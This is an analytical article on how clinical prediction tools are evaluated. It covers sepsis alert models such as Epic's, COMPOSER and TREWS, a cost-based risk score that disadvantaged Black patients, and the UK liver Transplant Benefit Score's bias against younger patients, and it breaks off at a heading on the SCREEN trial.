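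*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows that counting deaths caused as worse than deaths prevented can give odd results. A player can keep a gun with a one in six chance of killing them or switch to one with a one in seven chance. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching would kill the player in 5 of 42 equally likely cases and save them in 6. Under a rule that counts a death caused as twice as bad as a death prevented, the player should therefore keep the more dangerous gun.

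Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that each fail in people with a different genetic condition, one found in a sixth of the population and the other in a seventh. The failure rates are the same as before, but now changing antidotes means that particular people die whom the old one would have saved. They accept that giving extra weight to harm may make sense in this case, and propose averaging out pure chance before comparing the options. Koch and colleagues reply that, under mild conditions, this removes the extra weight on harm.

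A prediction tool could resemble either example. If its alerts distract a nurse at unpredictable moments, the harm falls on patients more or less at random. If the alerts prompt a treatment that is dangerous for people with a certain condition, the harm falls on patients with that condition each time.

When there are more than two options, comparing them two at a time can also produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented tuberculosis example in which at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Koch and colleagues agree that this can happen when the comparison changes with the options on offer. They avoid it by ranking each option together with all the outcomes possible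 for the patient.

Much of the disagreement is about what "harm" means. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist harm", in which a patient gets the option with the worse expected outcome given what is known about them. Counterfactual harm is individual harm, while interventionist harm is close to group harm. They argue that medical ethics often relies on the interventionist definition. If two treatments have equal average results, a doctor may properly use either, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They endorse neither approach, but they warn that policies designed to limit counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths, and that nobody can check directly whether such a policy has worked.

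### When the bounds are enough

A doctor who gives harm extra weight can sometimes decide to treat knowing only an upper bound on the share of patients harmed. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, point out that the harm-averse rule amounts to treating whenever that share, h, is less than (s₁ − s₀)/λ, where s₁ and s₀ are the recovery rates with and without treatment and λ is the extra weight on harm. In one of Dawid and Senn's own examples, treatment raises recovery by 28 percentage points and harms at most 12% of patients. If the share of patients helped must be more than three times the share harmed, λ is 2 and the limit is 14%, so the rule recommends treatment.

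When a clinical tool's average benefit is small, the upper bound on the share of patients harmed is rarely low enough to justify using it. For the tool that raises survival from 90% to 92%, the upper bound is 8%, which is low enough only if λ is below 0.25. A hospital that regarded a death caused as one and a half times as bad as a death prevented (λ = 0.5) could not decide from the trial alone whether to use the tool.

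Watson and Beckers lower the upper bound, by as much as half, by assuming that treatment never reduces any patient's chance of recovery. A patient may still do worse with treatment by chance. If that counts as harm, even a tool that leaves every patient's chance of survival at 90% "harms" 9% of patients (0.9 × 0.1) and saves as many. The assumption may be reasonable for some drugs, but it rules out harm to any group of patients, so it cannot help a hospital worried about a result like the one in the kidney alert trial.

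## Retrospective tests of sepsis prediction models

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early symptoms are vague, and many patients without sepsis also have them. A program that checks every patient's record every 15 minutes might detect a dangerous pattern before a busy clinician does.

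### The first test of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the record software used by many American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. Hundreds of hospitals had the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the model's first independent validation. They studied 38,455 stays in 2018 and 2019 at their own hospital, where the alert threshold was a score of 6, and found an AUC of 0.63.

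| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Epic's reply appears in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The company said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alerts. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers can see the full formula.

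AUC measures performance across all possible thresholds, so the choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC. Raising the threshold would also have caused the model to miss more cases. Responding to a later study, Epic acknowledged in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that higher thresholds also make alerts less timely.

### How definitions and timing change the result

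In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the government agencies that track sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

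The cutoff time for counting scores has a large effect on the results because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a patient's score is 3 until noon, when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score to 13, and at two o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every score before two o'clock will conclude that the model gave two hours' warning, while one who stops at noon will record a missed case.

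Kamran and colleagues measured this effect in 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
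| Only before the criteria and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, Epic's model was no better than guessing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' suspicions of sepsis. A shortage of early data also contributed. The AUC of the team's simple comparison model, which ignored clinicians' orders, fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. The larger fall for Epic's model, from 0.62 to 0.47, suggests that it depended partly on those orders.

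Even the formal criteria may be met too late to guide treatment. Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition, which hospital computers apply by looking for signs of organ damage around the time that clinicians take a culture and give antibiotics. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 153 clinicians using descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. They may suspect sepsis sooner in a survey than they would on a busy ward, but a prediction made three hours before Sepsis-3 onset could still come too late to help.

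### Missed cases and harm

According to Kamran and colleagues, the first Michigan study excluded stays in which the model could have shown clinicians an alert. The model's errors in that study, including the 1,709 missed cases, therefore show what it would have done and cannot have harmed the patients counted.

Even when a hospital uses the model, a patient whose sepsis it misses is not necessarily worse off than they would have been without it. Clinicians may recognise the sepsis themselves, as they often did at Michigan. The miss causes harm only if it reassures them and so delays treatment, and comparing scores with diagnoses cannot show whether that happens.

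The benefits are equally uncertain. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert might have helped the other 183. Fierce Healthcare quotes the study's figure of 7% for this group, which is a share of all patients with sepsis, not of those whom clinicians had missed.

Hospital records may also miss sepsis in some of the patients most in need of a warning. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that its Sepsis-3 criteria included only patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the patient counted as not having it, and a model that gave no alert would be scored as correct.

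### Differences between hospitals

The first version's accuracy varied widely from one hospital to another. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a research letter that covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer, or having several health conditions was more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

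Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital. At the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. But the AUC did not fall consistently as the sepsis rate rose. One hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of 0.60, while another with 8.2% had 0.70. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of sepsis rates, cancer and other illness, which probably tend to occur together.

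Data from within a single hospital give some support to the researchers' explanation. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of the clinical measurements studied had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. This contrast may be exaggerated, because significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the association. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only measurement associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

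Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health in New York reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools covering more than 2.3 million patients. No tool with more than one study had a pooled AUC above 0.79. The sepsis model's pooled AUC was 0.65, well below the range Epic had reported.

That figure comes from only three studies, all of which tested the first version of the model. One is the letter on nine hospitals. The other two are the Michigan studies, which covered overlapping periods at the same hospital and so probably counted some stays twice. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would learn more from the range, 0.54 to 0.72, than from the average.

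Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies tested its older models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. This is a fair reply for the newer model, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025. Another 95, with a total of 731 hospitals, had moved to the second version.

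### The second version

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula, and a hospital can train it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems and ran the old version silently on the same patients. The new version was more accurate at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

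The differences between hospitals remained. The AUC was lowest at Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University, the two systems that consisted of a single large referral hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, but Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. With each site's own threshold, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

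These figures leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches about 42% of all cases (0.6 × 69.9%). The excluded patients were already very ill when they arrived, though, so an alert could have gained them less than an hour.

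Clinicians at the four systems could see the new version's alerts, which may have made it look more accurate. If an alert prompts a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, and the alert then counts as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals adopted the new version, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version in silent mode at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals in Massachusetts. They trained it on local records and tested it on 198,494 encounters. The AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the one used in national surveillance. The patients and the model were the same each time, so a hospital comparing two published AUCs needs to know which definition of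 sepsis each study used.

For Sepsis-3, counting only scores from before clinicians had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC, a clear improvement on the first version of the model. But counting only scores from before the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. At Michigan, a lactate test had been the most common first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, so the newer model's AUC may still partly reflect their suspicions.

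The result also depends on how researchers combine a patient's many scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston, without local training. They first gave each stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. With this method, the AUC was 0.86.

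This method ignores false alerts that patients with sepsis had earlier in their stay. It also favours the model because most patients without sepsis go home quickly, which leaves little time for a false alert. The researchers then checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for each correct one.

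Many hospitals temporarily silence repeat alerts to reduce distraction for staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later, useful ones in patients who went on to develop sepsis. If so, silencing alerts could delay treatment for some patients, although the simulation did not test this.

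### How an overall AUC can hide a failing group

At Mass General Brigham the overall AUC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who had nearly three quarters of all the sepsis cases.

| Patients | With sepsis | Without sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit, not admitted | 374 | 134,789 | 0.92 |
| Admitted through the emergency department | 4,328 | 38,919 | 0.75 |
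| Admitted by other routes | 1,130 | 18,954 | 0.80 to 0.84, depending on route |
| All | 5,832 | 192,662 | 0.89 |

Patients admitted through the emergency department made up 74% of those with sepsis but only 20% of those without it. Another 70% of those without sepsis were not admitted. The overall AUC is based on pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. In only 15% of these pairs (0.74 × 0.20) had both patients been admitted through the emergency department. In another 52% (0.74 × 0.70), the patient with sepsis had been admitted that way and the other had not been admitted. Many pairs in this second set are easy to rank correctly, because most people who are not admitted are much less ill.

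Suppose the model had ranked patients admitted through the emergency department against each other no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5), but had ranked all other pairs of patients as well as before. The overall AUC would have fallen by only 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.04. The hospital would still have seen a respectable AUC of 0.85, even though the emergency group had most of the sepsis cases.

Emergency doctors do not know at first who will be admitted, so they need the model partly to distinguish the very ill from the less ill. For doctors on the wards, the comparison among admitted patients matters more. The model also did poorly among the 1,245 patients whom triage nurses placed in the most urgent category, a group that staff can identify on arrival. In this group, 18% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.74.

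Alerts can work poorly in a group even when the model's AUC there is high. Tuttle and colleagues used the same threshold for everyone and found an AUC of 0.87 in patients under 34, but the main risk for these patients was a missed case, because the model missed about 35 of their 54 sepsis cases. In patients over 69, the AUC was 0.75. The model caught two thirds of their sepsis cases but also flagged 32% of those without sepsis, so the main risk in this group was unnecessary treatment.

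Checks by sex and race would not have revealed these problems. Tuttle and colleagues found the same AUC, 0.86, in men and women, and a somewhat higher AUC in Black patients than in white patients. Wong and colleagues found no large differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those due to how common sepsis was in each group.

### Sepsis Watch and a model for children

Duke's Sepsis Watch has kept its accuracy better in a new setting than Epic's first version did. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on records of 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio and found AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960. These results do not establish that Sepsis Watch would work as well for patients already on a ward, because a model's accuracy can differ between parts of a hospital. In Dutta and colleagues'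 study, the AUC of Epic's second version for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

Valan and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.177 to 0.252. This is roughly the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, averaged over alert thresholds that range from catching few cases to catching nearly all. Even a model that ranks patients very well produces mostly false alerts when few patients have the disease.

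Sepsis is rarer still among children who come to emergency departments. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a commercial model at two emergency departments in a large children's health system. After the alert came into use, 1,114 of 331,061 visits, or 0.34%, involved sepsis. Suppose a model detects 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other children. In 10,000 visits, it would flag 27 of the 34 children with sepsis and about 500 without it, so about one alert in 19 would be correct.

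When researchers accounted for the hospital's threshold and the timing of alerts, the model was less accurate than its vendor had reported. They attribute such gaps to differences in patients, workflows and record-keeping. After the alert was introduced, children received fluids sooner, and there was no measured increase in average mortality despite the model's lower accuracy.

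## Audits of risk scores that decide who gets care

Clinicians may still recognise sepsis that a model has missed. But when a score decides who gets one of a limited number of places or organs, a patient it ranks too low may go without because the treatment went to someone else.

Auditors of a risk score can take patients with equal scores and check whether one group is sicker than the others. They can also look at who ranks low and work out which part of the calculation is responsible, for instance by entering the same patient twice with one characteristic changed.

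### A score that predicted cost

Health systems in the United States use commercial scores to identify patients whose complex needs call for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have worse access to care.

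An invented example shows how an accurate prediction can have this effect. Suppose there are 100 White and 100 Black patients. Each group has 20 patients with four chronic conditions, 20 with five, and so on up to eight. Each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient but only $1,500 for a Black patient. The model predicts these costs perfectly, and a care programme enrols everyone whose predicted cost is at least $12,000.

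| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost, White patients | Predicted cost, Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 7 | $14,000 | $10,500 |
| 8 | $16,000 | $12,000 |

White patients qualify with six conditions, but Black patients need eight, so the programme takes 60 White patients and 20 Black patients. Every patient costs exactly what the model predicted, so an auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong in either group. The auditor would find the fault only by comparing the score with a measure of illness.

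If the programme gave its 80 places to the sickest patients instead, it would take everyone with seven or eight conditions, 40 from each group. The Black share would rise from 25% to 50%. For the real score, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places stays the same, 288 of every 1,000 would shift from patients in other groups to Black patients.

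The audit did not follow the patients who missed out on extra help, so any harm to their health is inferred. Whether the score harmed Black patients as a group depends on how much good the extra help does and on how the health systems would have chosen patients without the score. Doctors choosing patients themselves might have passed over just as many Black patients. Even so, an organisation that wants to find its sickest patients has enough reason to stop ranking them by cost.

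### How the UK liver score works

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, changed how it shares out livers. Until then, the local transplant centre usually had first refusal and gave the liver to its sickest suitable patient. Under the new scheme, most livers from donors who die of a brain injury go to a named patient anywhere in the country. According to the British Liver Trust, these make up about half of all livers from deceased donors. Centres still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

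For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every suitable patient on the main waiting list and offers the liver to the patient with the highest. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the score as the area between two survival curves over five years:

score = ∫₀⁵ [T(t) − W(t)] dt.

T(t) is the patient's predicted chance of being alive after t years with that liver, and W(t) is the chance without a transplant. The area under a survival curve is the patient's expected time alive during the period it covers, so the score is the extra time the liver is predicted to give the patient within five years.

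Before choosing this rule, NHS Blood and Transplant compared it with two others by simulating all three on the 1,287 patients who joined the waiting list in 2013. The second rule ranks patients by need, giving priority to those likely to die soonest without a transplant, and the third ranks them by utility, giving priority to those likely to live longest with one.

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected patient-years |
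|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit gave the best results, but ranking by need alone prevented as many deaths and gave only 75 fewer patient-years. The totals come to about four years per patient, so the simulation seems to have had the same five-year limit as the score. If so, it could not show which rule would give patients the most years over their whole lives.

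### Why younger patients rank low

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had learned by accident that the score would decide whether she got a liver. She discovered how it treated younger people by using an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the five-year limit.

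About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most kinds of patient can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years with a new liver. Because T(t) is much the same for everyone, the ranking depends mainly on W(t), or how soon each patient would die without a transplant. Younger patients tend to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their scores, and the years they might live after the fifth are not counted.

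The following figures are invented, apart from the 4.5 years.

| | Patient aged 62 | Patient aged 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived in the next five without one | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Gain within five years** | **3.5** | **2** |
| Years lived in total with a transplant | 15 | 35 |
| Years lived in total without one | 1 | 4 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **14** | **31** |

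The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years from it. This choice is defensible if another liver will arrive in time, because the younger patient can wait and both may live. But the next liver may go to another older patient for the same reason.

Attia and colleagues found this pattern in a 2024 modelling study, which seven patient groups quote in a joint statement in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The median score, calculated from the records of Edinburgh's transplant unit, was 1,317 for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was equally severe by standard measures. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost equal, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, but without one it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely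 when their disease was too mild for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to be critically ill to score that high. Attia and colleagues cautioned that short follow-up and biased waiting-list records might make the predictions inaccurate.

The developers chose five years because they did not have longer follow-up data available. A patient group had warned them in 2015 that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

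### Why patients with liver cancer ranked low

The predictions looked wrong for patients with liver cancer. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues criticised the scheme's "implausible algorithm output". As Narayanan and colleagues describe the critique, changing a patient's record from no cancer to cancer, with everything else the same, increased their predicted survival without a transplant, which made a transplant appear less beneficial.

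NHS Blood and Transplant built separate survival models for patients with and without cancer, using 660 registrations for the first group and 3,859 for the second. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Either formula can look reasonable on its own, so someone has to run the same patient through both to see the fault.

Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the liver offering score in its first three years, not counting a suspension during the pandemic. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records that the scheme's monitoring committee had raised concerns about how few offers these patients were getting. The organisation began using revised estimates in October 2022. In 2025, patient groups were still asking whether the change had worked.

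Raj and colleagues defended the score in a reply in *The Lancet*, cited in a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay. They pointed out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify a lower rank for some of them, but it does not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen their predicted life without treatment.

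### A wrong target or an unfair goal

The cost score had the wrong target, because cost was only a stand-in for illness. Whether the liver score has the wrong target depends on what it is for. NHS Blood and Transplant's undated page *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the expected results as more life-years gained from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. If the aim is to gain life-years, a five-year limit measures the wrong thing. If the aim is to reduce deaths on the waiting list, it makes sense to put the patients who would die soonest first, and younger patients wait longer because of the aim itself, even if every prediction is correct.

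People who accept that goal can still think the result unfair. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients found it particularly unfair because younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older patients' disease more often came from habits such as drinking. Better data cannot settle whether the result is fair, or whether average gains can justify harm to a few.

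### What happened to patients

Patients seem to have done better on average at first. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that in the scheme's first two years deaths on the waiting list fell and patients survived longer after joining the list. Several of these researchers helped develop or monitor the scheme, and their before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the score from that of national sharing, which began at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing may account for some of the improvement.

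The later figures are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the change. Since then the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, but the pandemic disrupted transplants in some of those years.

None of these averages shows how younger patients fared. Attia and colleagues (2024) note that after the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients and death rates became equal across ages. Younger patients' smaller share of livers is a measured result, but worse survival among them is an inference, because death rates could have become equal through fewer deaths among older patients. The blog Super Punch (2024) quotes a BBC report that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60, but that figure does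 not show how long either group waited under the old rules.

Trivedi also told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant denied a similar claim about people under 40. Its spokesperson said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. A young adult could therefore rank first, but about two thirds of those who got livers did so without the score. One other route is for centres to allocate livers themselves, and PSC Support's *NLOS* calls these livers a lifeline for some patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in early adulthood.

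A score based only on survival also leaves out how waiting affects people, because it counts years of illness the same as years of good health. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, told the charity about waiting more than three years for it. By the second year, the patient was too ill to work and could do little but sleep on the sofa.

### The review of the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. According to PSC Support's description of a draft report, the reviewers recommended replacing the score with one based on need that includes quality of life and more clinical measures. They also wanted an appeals process and a tool for people to calculate their own priority. Meredith had found that doctors could not override the score and that she had no way to appeal.

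Ranking patients by need would not by itself help younger patients. The existing score already ranks people mostly by need, and it places younger patients low because it uses age to predict how long they can survive without a transplant. The recommendation that a new score should not use age as an unadjusted variable matters more to them. The Edinburgh figures suggest that older and younger patients would rank about equally if the new score used only measures of liver disease.

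At the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter to *The Lancet*. Patients may have to wait some time, since PSC Support notes that adjustments agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, still used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who was offered these livers, and age was still one of the score's inputs.

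## Before-and-after studies and trials of sepsis alerts

Most patients who trigger a sepsis alert do not have sepsis, even with Epic's newer model. But most studies of whether alerts save lives count deaths only among patients with sepsis, so they cannot detect harm to patients without it.

### How an alert can injure a patient without sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and often with large amounts of fluid. A common target is 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 litres for someone weighing 80 kilograms. In a patient with heart failure, the heart may be unable to pump the extra fluid, which can then build up in the lungs. A patient with kidney failure may be unable to get rid of the extra fluid. Heart failure can also set off an alert, because it can cause fast breathing and low blood pressure, two of the three signs in a simple sepsis score called qSOFA.

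Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and kidney damage. They also kill gut bacteria that normally hold back *Clostridioides difficile*, which can then cause severe diarrhoea. Bacteria that resist the drugs survive and may spread to other patients. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that linked a sepsis alert to more antibiotic use and more *C. difficile* infections.

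*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a trial of reminders to clinicians treating suspected sepsis. Many patients stopped antibiotics early, and many had negative cultures. These findings suggest that some patients received antibiotics they did not need, although a negative culture does not rule out sepsis.

### Before-and-after studies

COMPOSER is a neural network that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before its introduction with 1,152 from the 145 days after. In-hospital mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%.

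The researchers estimated a larger benefit of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives, because their statistical model predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alerts. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on a predicted rise that did not occur. The 95% interval for the prediction was wide, from 9.8% to 13.0%, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites.

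Death rates change for many reasons, including new treatments, staffing and the season. Statisticians call a gradual change of this kind a secular trend. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a 2025 study of 718,000 patients at four NHS trusts, shows how much such trends can affect a before-and-after comparison. Three of the trusts had introduced a sepsis screening tool. Before the researchers adjusted for trends or differences between patients, the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower in the later period at all four trusts. After they allowed for existing trends, the reduction was significant at two of the three trusts with the tool.

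Hospitals also tend to change several things at once. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a 2026 review of 17 studies of screening by staff, found that eight hospitals or groups of hospitals had introduced a new sepsis protocol along with the screening. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the screening from that of the protocol.

An alert can also change who counts as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases a month and 20 of those patients die. An alert then leads doctors to diagnose 25 additional, milder cases, all in patients who would have survived anyway. Mortality falls from 20% to 16% (20 of 125), although the alert has saved nobody. Arabi and colleagues suspect that this effect explains some of the large mortality reductions in earlier studies.

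It could also have affected the COMPOSER result. The two departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis cases a day before the alerts and 7.9 a day after. If the additional patients were all mild cases who would have survived without a diagnosis, mortality among the rest was about 10.5%, slightly higher than before. But the patients' typical severity scores did not change, and the later period ran from December to April, when more infections are expected.

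Boussina and colleagues did not evaluate how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis. The hospital has since worked to reduce false alerts. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a version in which a language model reviews uncertain cases for other explanations, such as heart failure. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that clinicians accepted this version more readily and that it did not delay antibiotics.

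### Comparing answered and unanswered alerts

The best-known study of a machine-learning sepsis alert evaluated the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. The mortality analysis, published in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others. The study did not compare patients with and without the tool.

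Every patient in the TREWS comparison had an alert, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster for patients who were already more likely to survive. The results may therefore not show that TREWS reduced mortality, although Scientific American said they suggested it had.

Suppose 100 patients have typical signs of sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 100 have confusing signs and 20% die. Suppose also that answering an alert faster does not affect survival. Doctors promptly confirm 80 alerts in the first group and 40 in the second. Mortality is then 13.3% among patients with promptly confirmed alerts (16 of 120) and 17.5% among the others (14 of 80).

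The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill patients were and how they first presented, which would remove much of a difference like this. They could not adjust for factors missing from the records, such as a doctor's impression at the bedside or how busy a ward was. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if doctors answered alerts fastest for the patients who looked most ill.

The COMPOSER study's analysis of antibiotic timing has a similar problem. For the same hypothetical 80-year-old man, its statistical model predicted antibiotics after 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a doctor immediately, and after 14.5 hours if the nurse saw no sign of infection. Some of that gap must exist because nurses were responding to real differences between patients.

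### The SCREEN trial

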